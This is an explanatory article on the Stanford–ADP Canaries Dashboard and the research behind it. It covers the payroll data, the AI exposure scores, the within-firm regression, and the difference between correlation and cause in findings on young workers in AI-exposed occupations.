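# The Canaries Dashboard: monthly tracking of entry-level employment in AI-exposed occupations

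## What is the Canaries Dashboard, and why was it built?

The Canaries Dashboard is a free public website that tracks monthly US employment, comparing occupations where AI could do much of the work with those where it could do little. Its charts also split workers by age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research, the economics arm of the payroll company ADP, launched it on 10 June 2026. It continues "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", an August 2025 study by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that in the years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was falling behind that of other workers.

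### The people and institutions behind it

The Digital Economy Lab, part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, studies how digital technologies change work, organisations and the economy. Brynjolfsson directs the lab. He came to Stanford in 2020 after three decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and was among the first to measure how much information technology adds to productivity. He also co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures AI in businesses. Chandar, a labour economist, and Chen, who studies how firms adopt technology, work with him at Stanford.

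ADP is the largest payroll provider in the United States. It pays about one in six American workers, or more than 26 million people, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the research note released with the dashboard. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, leads ADP Research, which was already publishing a monthly National Employment Report from the company's records. The dashboard uses a much smaller subset of those records (about 25,000 firms, with 4.6 million workers in November 2022), so its results may differ from the report's.

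Under the arrangement, the lab gets access to anonymised payroll data and produces the charts. Richardson later announced in *Canaries Dashboard* that ADP Research would also summarise the main figures for its readers each month. The wider Stanford project has philanthropic support, chiefly from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Siegel Family Endowment.

### What a visitor can look up

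The dashboard is one of three trackers on the lab's AI Economic Indicators platform. The Adoption Monitor, presented under the heading *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies* (2026), collects surveys of how many people and companies use AI. The Takeoff Tracker, renamed the Transformation Tracker by August 2026, follows 12 economy-wide series, such as productivity growth and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The lab uses it to look for the explosive growth that the economist William Nordhaus called an economic singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reports no decisive evidence of such growth so far.

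The lab considers the Canaries Dashboard the highest-profile of the three, according to *'It's not going away'*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Visitors need to know a few terms to read its charts.

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could speed up or do. An occupation can have high exposure even where its workers don't use AI. High exposure also doesn't mean that jobs must disappear. If AI lets each worker produce more, an employer may need fewer of them, or the work may become cheap enough that customers want much more of it and employment rises.

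The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by this score and divides them into five exposure quintiles of roughly 146 occupations each, from the first (least exposed) to the fifth (most exposed). Software developers and customer service representatives are in the fifth quintile, and stock clerks are in the second. Home health aides belong to a cluster of occupations that spans the first and second. The number of workers varies widely between quintiles. In November 2022, the fifth held 38.3% of the workers in the sample and the first held 6.4%.

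The dashboard defines early-career workers as those aged 22 to 25. It has no direct measure of experience, so a 24-year-old who has worked since age 18 counts as early-career, while a 40-year-old in the first month of a new profession does not.

Most of the charts plot an employment index, which is the number of workers in a group divided by the number in that group in November 2022. An index of 0.9 means that the group has shrunk by a tenth since ChatGPT appeared. Visitors can see the index for all workers by exposure quintile, or pick an age group and compare the five quintiles within it. Separate charts track software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides by age, the only four occupations that the dashboard page charts by name.

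Another set of charts sorts occupations by how people use AI in them. It distinguishes automation use, where the user hands over the whole task, from complementary use, where the user and the AI work on it together. The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a record of how people use the AI model Claude. The page also breaks the results down by gender and shows how the sample divides among ages and quintiles, which helps readers judge how many people each line represents. The lab updates the results monthly.

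### Why official statistics fall short

The US government publishes a lot of employment data, but no official series does a good job of combining a narrow occupation, a narrow age group and a recent month. Finding out how young programmers are doing requires all three, so it takes data from a payroll company.

The most detailed official source on occupations is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics programme, a survey that the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics sends to employers twice a year. It produces estimates for about 830 occupations, more than the dashboard has. But the survey collects no demographic information, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions*, so it cannot distinguish 23-year-old developers from 53-year-old ones. It is also slow, as the bureau generally publishes the estimates for May in the following March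 or April. To get reliable numbers for small occupations, the bureau pools three years of responses, covering 1.1 million workplaces. A sudden drop in one occupation would therefore reach the published figures late, and mixed with answers that employers gave more than two years earlier. The bureau warns that this pooling limits the data's use for tracking change over time.

The bureau directs people who want data on age to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. Its results come out quickly and include both age and occupation, but the sample is small, so very few people remain in each group once analysts divide respondents by occupation and age. If the survey reached twenty developers under 26 one month and seventeen the next, that would look like a 15% fall, but it could easily be an accident of who was sampled. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tried their analysis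 on this survey in the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* and found a great deal of this kind of noise.

Other official sources also have gaps. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages uses tax data and counts almost every job in the country, but only once a quarter and without the breakdown by occupation and age that the question requires. The bureau's survey of job openings has no figures by occupation. The American Community Survey is an annual household survey, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with it in August 2026, they could do so only through 2024.

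This left a gap in the public data. For example, according to an explanation that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes on his blog, no public data could describe developers aged 22 to 25 in May 2025 with reasonable confidence.

Payroll records avoid much of this because employers produce them in the course of paying people. They arrive quickly and cover millions of workers, enough to leave a usable number in a group as narrow as customer service representatives aged 22 to 25. But nobody designed them as a sample of the country. Firms choose to buy ADP's services, and the dashboard uses only some of those firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges on the dashboard page that its sample represents neither the whole US labour market nor all of ADP's clients, and it offers the dashboard as a complement to the official surveys. That seems right, since the surveys are better for tracking the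 whole labour market and the payroll data for an early look at small groups within it.

### From a single study to a monthly tracker

The dashboard was built as a permanent website partly because of how other economists received the 2025 study, which had already used ADP's records. As Lichtenberg recounts, critics blamed the decline on higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies, remote work and lingering disruption from the pandemic. Several of those explanations imply that the decline should be temporary. Monthly updates can show whether employment recovers or keeps falling after the period covered by a single paper.

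The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) described a broader purpose when it announced the platform. It argued that traditional economic statistics are poorly suited to tracking AI's effects on work, because AI can change individual tasks and the statistics may show the change only long after it has happened, if at all. Brynjolfsson said, "We are flying blind into one of the most consequential periods in world history." The platform is intended for policymakers, researchers, employers and workers.

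In *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, Richardson complained that forecasts and guesswork had dominated the debate about AI and jobs, and presented the dashboard as a way to detect changes in particular occupations and career stages before they appear in national totals. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) returned to the subject in August with *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They wrote that they did not mean to declare the effects of AI on work settled, only to "make them measurable".

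### The canary idea

The dashboard is named after the canaries that coal miners once carried underground. Poisonous gas overcame the birds before the men, so a canary in distress gave the miners time to leave. The dashboard is based on similar reasoning. New technologies have rarely affected all work at once. They have replaced some jobs and left others alone or made them more productive. If AI follows the same course, some groups will be affected first, and researchers who watch those groups may see AI's effects before they are visible elsewhere.

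Entry-level employment needs to be tracked closely because a large fall in it could barely change total employment. Early-career workers made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022. (The home page of its platform, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, gives 7.0%, a difference too small to matter here.) If employment among these workers fell by 10% and nothing else changed, total employment in the sample would fall by 0.74%. If employment among everyone else grew by just 1%, the total would rise. The researchers are concerned with a fall confined to the more exposed occupations. In a closely related sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that about 57% of early-career workers were in the two most exposed quintiles. A 10% fall among those workers alone would lower total employment by only about 0.4%, spread over however many months the fall took.

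The comparison with canaries in a mine may not hold for workers of different ages. Gas that overcomes a canary will also overcome a miner who stays long enough, but AI might take over the simpler tasks that employers used to give to beginners while making experienced colleagues more valuable. In that case, the trouble would stay with young workers. It could also spread to older workers as the systems improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. It is therefore only a hypothesis that young workers are an early signal for everyone else, and readers can check it against the charts for older age groups.

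### Correlation and cause

The dashboard can show a correlation, such as slower employment growth among young people in occupations with higher exposure scores. Saying that AI caused the difference is a stronger claim, because it means the difference would have been smaller or absent without AI. Testing that claim directly would require knowing, for example, how many young developers American firms would have employed by now if nobody had released ChatGPT, which payroll records can't show.

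The distinction matters because exposed occupations have other things in common. They are more often well-paid office jobs, employ more graduates, and are easier to do from home. Anything that has hurt young office workers since late 2022 could open a gap between the first and fifth quintiles that looks the same on a chart as one caused by AI.

In the launch announcement, Richardson described the data as offering "a near real-time view of how AI is reshaping work", which assumes that AI is causing the change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is more careful on the dashboard page, stating that the dashboard measures a correlation between exposure and employment "rather than a causal link between the two". The monthly charts compare headcounts without adjusting for education, interest rates or remote work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen attempt such adjustments in their study.

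## What did the 2025 study find?

Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly AI-exposed occupations fell by about 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6% to 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported these changes in headcount, with no statistical adjustment, in the first version of their study, dated 26 August 2025. The study became better known for its estimate of a 13% decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations relative to those in the least exposed. That estimate comes from a regression that compares workers within the same firm. The second version, dated 13 November 2025, raised it to 16%.

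### The payroll sample

The August version used ADP records from January 2021 to July 2025, and the November version extended them to September. The August version included only firms with earnings records for every month of its period, so that companies joining or leaving ADP would not affect the figures. It covered full-time employees aged 18 to 70 and excluded the about 30% of workers in ADP's system who have no recorded job title.

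The remaining sample had 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. By comparison, the government's Current Population Survey reached 26 to 53 software developers of that age in a month.

The authors divided workers into six age groups: 22–25, 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over. They measured changes from October 2022, one month before the dashboard's starting point.

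### What the headcounts showed

The 6% fall was among young workers in the fourth and fifth exposure quintiles combined. In the same quintiles, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 rose by about 9%. In the other three quintiles, employment grew by 6% to 13% depending on the age group, and young workers did about as well as everyone else. Neither youth nor high exposure was therefore associated with a decline on its own.

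Some occupations changed much more than the average. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025. For customer service workers of the same age, the fall was nearly 11%, according to Richardson's commentary *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data*, which ADP published the week the study was released and later corrected. Older workers in both occupations did better.

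Brynjolfsson and colleagues also charted four occupations with a range of exposure scores:

- Marketing and sales managers, in the fourth quintile, showed a smaller version of the same decline among the young.
- Among production supervisors, in the third, young workers' employment grew, but less than that of colleagues over 35.
- Stock clerks, in the second, showed no obvious difference by age.
- Among health aides, whom the authors placed in the first, employment of young workers grew faster than that of older ones.

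These are hand-picked examples, so the averages across whole quintiles are better evidence.

In November, Brynjolfsson and colleagues again reported an overall decline of 6%, this time for the period to September 2025. Only their regression estimate was larger than in the earlier version.

### The six facts

The authors organised the study around six facts. The conclusion of the August version listed them in roughly these terms:

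1. In software development, customer support and other highly AI-exposed occupations, early-career employment has fallen substantially.
2. Employment across the economy continues to grow, but growth for young workers has been stagnant.
3. Entry-level employment has fallen where people use AI to automate work, but has changed little where AI augments it.
4. The declines remain after the authors control for firm-time effects, with a 13% relative decline for young workers in the most exposed occupations.
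5. The adjustment is more visible in employment than in pay.
6. The patterns hold in occupations unaffected by remote work and in samples constructed in other ways.

The second fact follows partly from the first. Employment of young workers grew in less exposed occupations and shrank in more exposed ones, so their total employment hardly changed.

The fifth finding is based on annual base salary, adjusted for inflation, which showed little difference in trend between age groups or exposure quintiles. The salary figures exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares. The authors suggested that wages may be "sticky", meaning that employers are slow to change them even when they want fewer workers. If so, AI would affect the number of jobs before it affected pay. In November they added another possibility, that AI raises wages for as many workers as it hurts.

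For the sixth finding, the authors repeated the analysis without computer occupations and then without firms in the information sector. They also looked at jobs that are hard to do from home, including some highly exposed ones such as bank teller and travel agent. In each case, young workers in more exposed occupations still did worse. Adding part-time and temporary workers also made little difference.

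### Why compare workers inside the same firm?

The headcounts could be misleading if exposed young workers tend to work for different kinds of companies than other young workers do. For example, if many exposed young workers are at firms that rely on borrowed money, their employment would fall when interest rates rise and those firms cut staff of every kind, even if AI had nothing to do with it.

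To deal with this, the authors compared exposure quintiles within each firm. They took the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in each quintile, at each firm, in each month, and fitted an equation that can be written in simplified form as:

log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

Here y is the number of workers, E[y] is the number the equation predicts, f is the firm, q is the exposure quintile and t is the month. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so each term on the right acts as a multiplier on the headcount.

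The first term, α, is the firm-quintile effect, a constant for each quintile at each firm that captures the firm's usual mix of jobs. A hospital employs many aides and few programmers every month, and α prevents that permanent difference from being mistaken for a change.

The second term, β, is the firm-time effect. It has one value for each firm in each month, and that value applies equally to all five quintiles. If a firm cuts every kind of job by a tenth, β falls enough to account for the whole cut.

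The authors were interested in the remaining term, γ, which measures how employment in a quintile has changed since October 2022 compared with employment in the first quintile, after accounting for the other two terms. They estimated γ separately for each month, which let them plot how the gap developed.

The study used a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of headcount would not work because some firms had no young workers in a given quintile in some months, and zero has no logarithm.

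### An example with one firm and two occupations

A hypothetical hospital company employs 100 nursing aides and 50 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 in October 2022. The aides are in the first exposure quintile and the representatives are in the fifth. The company loses a large contract and cuts both groups by 10%. Over the same period, something else reduces the number of representatives by a further 20%. The table shows the result and what would have happened if the company had kept the contract.

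| Workers aged 22–25 | October 2022 | July 2025, contract lost | July 2025, contract kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing aides | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Customer service representatives | 50 | 36 | 40 |
| Change in representatives | – | −28% | −20% |
| Change relative to aides | – | −20% | −20% |

With the contract lost, the number of representatives falls 28%, from 50 to 36, and the number of aides falls to 90% of its original level. Dividing the representatives' 0.72 by the aides' 0.90 gives 0.80, a relative decline of 20%. With the contract kept, the calculation is 0.80 divided by 1, so the relative decline is 20% whether or not the contract is lost.

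The regression does this across many firms at once and finds the values of γ that best fit all of them together.

The example also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it can't identify what caused the extra 20% fall among representatives. A chatbot could have caused it, but so could a decision to move the call centre abroad, because a firm-time effect removes only what affects all quintiles at the firm equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggested that companies might have hired too many people in exposed jobs after the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. The sixth fact was partly an attempt to test such explanations.

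The comparison also leaves out small employers. The authors used only firms with at least 10 workers in the age group in every month and an average of about two in each quintile. They wrote in 2025 that the results were not sensitive to these limits, but when they revised the data in 2026, they found the within-firm estimates less stable.

### The 13% and 16% estimates

In the August regression, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 12 log points in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. A log point is 0.01 on the natural log scale, or about 1% for small changes. The later revision lists the unrounded August declines as 11.7 log points for the fifth, most exposed quintile and 10.5 for the fourth, both statistically significant. In the November version by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the decline was 15 log points. Estimates for older age groups were much smaller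 and not statistically significant in either version.

The study reports these results as relative declines of 13% and 16%, which seem slightly too large. Declines of 12 and 15 log points are falls of about 11% and 14%. The published figures match the percentages for increases of 12 and 15 log points. In the hospital example, the same gap puts the representatives' index 20% below the aides' and the aides' index 25% above the representatives', but only the 20% is a decline. The discrepancy is about two percentage points, too little to change the finding.

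The 6% figure compares the number of young workers in exposed occupations with the number in 2022. The 13% figure compares them with young workers in the least exposed occupations, so it can grow when the exposed group shrinks or the other group expands. It is therefore not the share of young workers' jobs that disappeared. The authors described the regression estimate as similar in size to the gap in the raw data, which suggests that shocks to whole firms explained little of the gap.

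In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues switched to a simpler measure that needs no regression. It was 19% for June 2026 and 15% for July 2025. Because the measure changed, the 19% is not directly comparable with the earlier 13% and 16%.

### What the authors claimed about cause

In both versions, the authors called their results "consistent with the hypothesis" that generative AI had begun to affect entry-level employment. They also cautioned that factors besides AI might have influenced the results.

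Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a firmer claim about the regression, writing that the trends did not come from shocks to firms that happened to employ many exposed young workers. That follows from the method, at least for shocks that affect all jobs at a firm equally. But it does not show that AI was responsible, because the data did not identify which firms had adopted AI. An exposed worker at a company that had never used AI counted the same as one at a company that used it every day. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that better data on adoption by firms would help future researchers estimate causal effects.

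The authors were less cautious elsewhere in the study. Its subtitle refers to "Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence", which presupposes that AI caused the changes. In the introduction to the August version, they also wrote that exposure scores had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models came into wide use. Later in that version, they acknowledged as a concern that, by their main measure, employment in the most exposed quintile had been growing more slowly since around 2020. They did not see this earlier slowdown when they ranked occupations by actual use of Claude.

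Brynjolfsson and colleagues prepared slides on the November results for a conference in January 2026. In them, Chen gave her own view that AI's effect on total employment was probably small at that point, but that it "may be diminishing hiring" for entry-level jobs exposed to AI.

### How the press reported it

News reports often presented the correlation as causal. CBS News' *New study sheds light on what kinds of workers are losing jobs* opened with "Artificial intelligence is replacing entry-level workers". It also reported a decline of roughly 20% for young workers in both software engineering and customer service, although ADP's corrected figure for customer service was nearly 11%.

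Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in the *Fortune* article *First-of-its-kind Stanford study* that the results suggested the "AI revolution" was driving weak employment growth among young workers. The authors had attributed the weak growth to declining employment in AI-exposed jobs, which does not explain why employment in those jobs declined. Lichtenberg also wrote that the analysis ruled out pandemic disruption and interest rates, but the authors' tests could not support so strong a conclusion.

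The text of *TIME*'s article, *A New Stanford Analysis Reveals Who's Losing Jobs to AI* (Chow, 2025), was more careful than its headline. Chow noted that Brynjolfsson had refrained from saying that AI was definitely causing unemployment, but also reported him as saying that the team had ruled out remote work and changes in education as explanations. Brynjolfsson used causal language with CBS News too, saying that older workers have knowledge that language models lack, "so they're not being replaced as much by them". The headline of Richardson's commentary for ADP, which had supplied the data, answered the question with a "Yes". Journalists therefore had some encouragement from the people behind the study to describe the link as causal.

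The phrase "losing jobs" in the CBS and *TIME* headlines can also mislead, because it suggests dismissals. The 2025 study counted how many people were employed in each age group. The count for young workers also falls when they turn 26 or leave for another job and their employer doesn't hire someone young to replace them.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that they did not believe AI was the sole determinant of employment and did not encourage others to interpret their results that way.

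## How are payroll records turned into the dashboard's figures?

Each month the Stanford Digital Economy Lab selects firms with a long enough payroll history, finds each worker's occupation, and sorts the occupations by an AI exposure score from 2023. To get the dashboard's figures, it counts the workers in each age group and exposure quintile and divides each count by the same group's count in November 2022.

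### Choosing the firms

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps only firms that were in ADP's records throughout a five-year period, so that every month covers the same employers (a balanced sample). At the launch in June 2026, that period ended in April 2026 and about 25,000 firms qualified, according to the lab.

As in the 2025 study, this rule keeps companies that join or leave ADP from affecting the figures. In the August 2026 revision of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that total employment in their balanced sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, but fell by 3.7% when they let firms enter and leave. Official US nonfarm payroll employment grew by 3.1%.

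Employment in the balanced sample may grow faster than national employment because the sample includes only firms that survived, and those firms are more likely to be expanding. A group's employment index can therefore be above 1 even if employment in that group didn't rise nationally. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, provided that including only surviving firms raises growth by about the same amount in each.

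The lab moves the five-year window forward by one month with each release, which can change past figures. It drops firms that have just closed or left ADP, removing their workers from every month of the chart, including the months when those firms still employed them. It adds firms that have just completed five years with ADP, also for every month.

Suppose a sample has two firms, each with 100 young developers in November 2022. By April 2026 one has 80 and the other has 60, so the index for April is 140 divided by 200, or 0.70. If the second firm then closes, the next release includes only the first, and the index for April becomes 0.80. With 25,000 firms the revisions should be far smaller, but comparisons between two months are still more reliable when both figures come from the same release.

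The five-year rolling window will also exclude the index's base month, November 2022, once it runs from December 2022 to November 2027. By then the lab will need a longer window or a new base.

### Finding each worker's occupation

Payroll records contain job titles, and ADP has more than 7,000 standardised ones, including "Search engine optimization specialist". Its research team assigns each title to an occupation in the government's Standard Occupational Classification, using the job description, industry, location and other information.

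The dashboard includes only workers with an occupation code, who numbered 4.6 million in November 2022. Leaving out the others could distort the results if their employment changed differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that trends in missing codes differed little between age groups but more between industries. They also found a spike in missing codes in September and October 2025. Workers aren't counted in months when their code is missing, so a spike can look like a fall in employment.

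For the August 2026 revision, the authors filled in each missing code with the same worker's most recent earlier code or, if there was none, the next later one. The lab does not mention this step in its description of the dashboard. The choice affects the size of the decline in employment among early-career workers in the fifth quintile. By June 2026, their employment was 8% below its November 2022 level when the authors filled in no codes, 7% below when they used only earlier codes, and 12% below when they used both earlier and later codes.

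Employment fell in all three cases, so the direction of the result supports the conclusion by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the method of filling in codes does not drive their findings. But the method does affect the size of the decline, since a 12% decline is 50% larger than an 8% one. This is probably because using later codes adds workers to the early months, including November 2022, which raises the starting level for every later comparison.

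### Scoring occupations for AI exposure

The exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in 2024. Three of its four authors were affiliated with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The researchers started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. The version they used had 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations.

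For each task, raters judged whether a language model could reduce the time a worker needed by at least half, with no loss of quality. They chose between three main ratings:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model would not halve the time, or would make the result worse.
- **E1, direct exposure:** the model could halve the time on its own, through an interface such as ChatGPT.
- **E2, exposure through added software:** the model could not do so on its own, but software built on top of it could.

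The instructions described a worker with average expertise and a model that handled only text, took in up to 2,000 words at a time and had no facts from the past year. They also gave examples. Repairing faulty products is E0 because most of the work is manual. Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, a task of computer research scientists, is E1. Prescribing allergy medication is E2 because a model can suggest a diagnosis and write the prescription, but a doctor still has to decide. Tasks that required image capabilities had a separate rating, which the authors merged with E2 in their analysis.

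People and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues presented the human ratings as their main results. The dashboard largely follows the method of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use the GPT-4 ratings.

The version of the score that they use is called beta:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 and E2 are the shares of an occupation's tasks that have each rating. E2 tasks count half because someone would first have to invest in the additional software. O*NET labels tasks as "core" or "supplemental", and core tasks get twice the weight of supplemental ones. Beta ranges from 0, when none of the tasks are exposed, to 1, when all of them are E1.

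The table calculates beta for an invented clerical job with five tasks.

| Task | Type | Rating | Points | Weight | Points × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write routine letters | Core | E1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Find answers in company records | Core | E2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Sort and deliver post | Core | E0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Summarise short reports | Supplemental | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set up meeting rooms | Supplemental | E0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
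| **Total** | | | | **8** | **4** |

Dividing 4 by 8 gives a beta of 0.5.

Proofreaders are a real example near the top of the scale. Weighting all tasks equally, Eloundou and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated 90.9% of proofreaders' tasks E1, and that the occupation's beta is 95.5%. Those numbers fit an occupation with eleven tasks, ten rated E1 and one rated E2, because 10 divided by 11 is 0.909 and 10.5 divided by 11 is 0.955.

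An occupation gets a beta of 0.5 if half of its tasks are E1 and the rest are E0. It gets the same score if every task is E2, even if nobody has built the software yet. A beta of 0.5 therefore does not mean that AI could do half of a job.

### How reliable are the scores?

The ratings for individual tasks are rough. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on about 66% of them. With slightly different instructions, GPT-4 gave the same rating as before 76% of the time. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed more closely on whole occupations, where some of the errors average out.

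A few results look strange. GPT-4 gave mathematicians the highest beta of any occupation, while the human raters gave it to survey researchers. Barbers also scored as fairly exposed. Eloundou and colleagues attributed this to not weighting tasks by their importance to the job.

Random errors in the exposure ratings would put some occupations in the wrong quintile. That would usually make the quintiles look more alike, so it is unlikely to explain a gap between them. The finding also doesn't depend on one set of ratings. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, they found each time that employment of early-career workers had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022 in the most exposed quintile and had grown in the least exposed quintiles.

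A bigger concern for a monthly tracker is that the ratings are from early 2023. The AI company Cohere, in *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), cites an index that rates current AI capabilities about 26 percentage points above those of the model behind the scores. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that exposure scores lose validity quickly as AI improves and need to be revalidated regularly.

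Keeping the old scores leaves each occupation in the same quintile, so re-rating can't cause a change in the charts. But an occupation whose work AI has only recently become able to do will stay in a low quintile. If employers begin to hire fewer young people in that occupation, employment in the supposedly less exposed group will fall and the gap between quintiles will narrow, even though AI's effect has spread.

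Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that exposure measures capture some of the variation in how much workers use AI, but far from all of it. Clerical and administrative occupations tended to score high relative to their use of AI, and many of them are in the fifth quintile, including office clerks, bookkeepers and legal secretaries.

### Why the quintiles have such different sizes

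The lab ranks occupations by beta and divides them into quintiles of about 146 occupations each, without weighting them by employment. The table shows each quintile's share of workers in the dashboard's sample in November 2022. The example occupations are among the largest in the study's closely related sample.

| Exposure quintile | Share of workers | Examples of large occupations |
|---|---|---|
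| First (least exposed) | 6.4% | Freight and stock movers, housekeeping cleaners, forklift operators |
| Second | 13.7% | Maintenance workers, nursing assistants, security guards |
| Third | 13.9% | Registered nurses, retail salespeople, lorry drivers |
| Fourth | 27.7% | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts |
| Fifth (most exposed) | 38.3% | Customer service representatives, accountants, software developers |

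The official classification divides manual work finely, with separate occupations for operators of wood-sawing, grinding and textile-winding machines, all in the first quintile. Office occupations such as customer service representative are much broader. Dividing the 4.6 million workers according to the table gives an average of about 2,000 per occupation in the first quintile and 12,000 in the fifth. The types of firm in the sample add to the imbalance, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that highly exposed occupations were overrepresented in their ADP data compared with national surveys.

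"The most exposed fifth" of occupations therefore contains almost two-fifths of workers. Its scores also vary widely. In the data of Eloundou and colleagues, a quarter of occupations had a GPT-4 beta of at least 0.50 and the highest was 1.00, so the top fifth probably begins not far above 0.50. If the lab had instead put a fifth of workers in each group, the top group would have about half as many workers and include only occupations with higher scores.

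Once the lab has formed the quintiles, it counts the workers in each, so large occupations have the most influence on each line. A 10% fall in the number of customer service representatives affects the fifth quintile's index much more than a 10% fall in the number of travel agents.

### Counting workers by age

Next, the lab divides the workers in each quintile by age. For privacy reasons, the ADP data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used include each worker's year of birth but not the exact date. They estimated the month from national birth statistics, so they may have put some workers close to a birthday in the wrong age group.

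The employment index is each count divided by its November 2022 level. A group that shrank from 50,000 workers in November 2022 to 43,800 in April 2026 has an April 2026 index of 0.876.

The index follows an age group whose members change over time. The early-career group covers ages 22 to 25, and April 2026 was 41 months after November 2022. If ages were evenly spread, about 85% of the people in the group in November 2022 had turned 26 by April 2026, so a comparison of the two months is mostly between different people.

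### Three ways to quote the same change

The lab quotes changes in employment in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- The **year-over-year change** compares a month with the same month one year earlier. The dashboard's headline indicators use it.
- The **annualised rate** is the average yearly growth since November 2022. The results section of the launch note uses it.
- The **total change** covers the whole period since November 2022. Readers can get it from the charts by subtracting 1 from the employment index.

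If I is the index now and m is the number of months since November 2022, the calculations are:

Year-over-year change = I ÷ (I twelve months earlier) − 1

Total change = I − 1

Annualised rate = I^(12/m) − 1

To turn an annualised rate g back into a total change, the formula is (1 + g)^(m/12) − 1.

At the launch, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported annualised rates of change for early-career workers of −3.8% in the most exposed occupations and +2.0% in the least exposed. Over the 41 months to April 2026, or about 3.42 years, these rates compound to a total decline of about 12% in the most exposed occupations (0.962^3.42 ≈ 0.876) and a total increase of about 7% in the least exposed (1.020^3.42 ≈ 1.070).

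Multiplying 3.8% by 3.42 gives a decline of 13%, which is slightly too large because each year's percentage loss applies to a group that has already shrunk.

The difference between −12% and +7% is 19 percentage points. This differs from the 19% shortfall in the August 2026 revision, which compares the two most exposed quintiles with the other three and uses data through June. Employment in the most exposed quintile was about 18% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed quintile (0.876 / 1.070 ≈ 0.82).

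The year-over-year change can differ a lot from the annualised rate. The table shows two hypothetical groups that both reach an index of 0.876 in April 2026.

| | Index, April 2025 | Index, April 2026 | Year-over-year change | Annualised rate | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.930 | 0.876 | −5.8% | −3.8% | −12.4% |
| Group B | 0.900 | 0.876 | −2.7% | −3.8% | −12.4% |

Group A's decline has accelerated and group B's has slowed, but only the year-over-year change shows this difference. That measure also limits the effect of seasonal hiring, because it compares figures from the same time of year. The annualised rate changes more slowly because it averages each new month with all the months since November 2022.

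### What the design leaves out

The balanced sample excludes new firms and firms that close. If young developers take jobs at start-ups instead of established companies, the dashboard shows the decline at the established companies but not the new jobs. It also misses the jobs lost when firms close. More generally, the charts give a limited view of workers' moves between employers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let firms enter and leave their sample. This only partly answers the concern, because ADP's clients may not reflect the formation of new businesses. The study's sample is weighted towards larger firms, and very few firms in it have fewer than 10 employees.

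The exposure score also leaves out demand, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges. If AI lets each customer service representative answer twice as many questions, an employer needs half as many representatives, unless customers also ask twice as many questions. The score is the same either way. The lab intends to try other exposure measures, including one from OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework.

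### How the dashboard differs from ADP's jobs report and the study

ADP's National Employment Report estimates private-sector employment in the United States. It uses more comprehensive payroll data, without the dashboard's requirements for five years of history and an occupation code. The report is the better guide to total employment, but it does not sort workers by AI exposure.

The August 2026 revision is much closer to the dashboard, but its sample is not identical. The table compares the three.

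| | National Employment Report | Canaries Dashboard | August 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | A broader set of ADP clients | Firms with five years of history, in a window that moves each month | Firms present every month from January 2021 to June 2026 |
| Workers | Occupation code not required | All workers with an occupation code | Full-time workers under 70 with an occupation code |
| Missing occupation codes | Not a reason for exclusion | Worker left out | Filled in from the worker's own history where possible |

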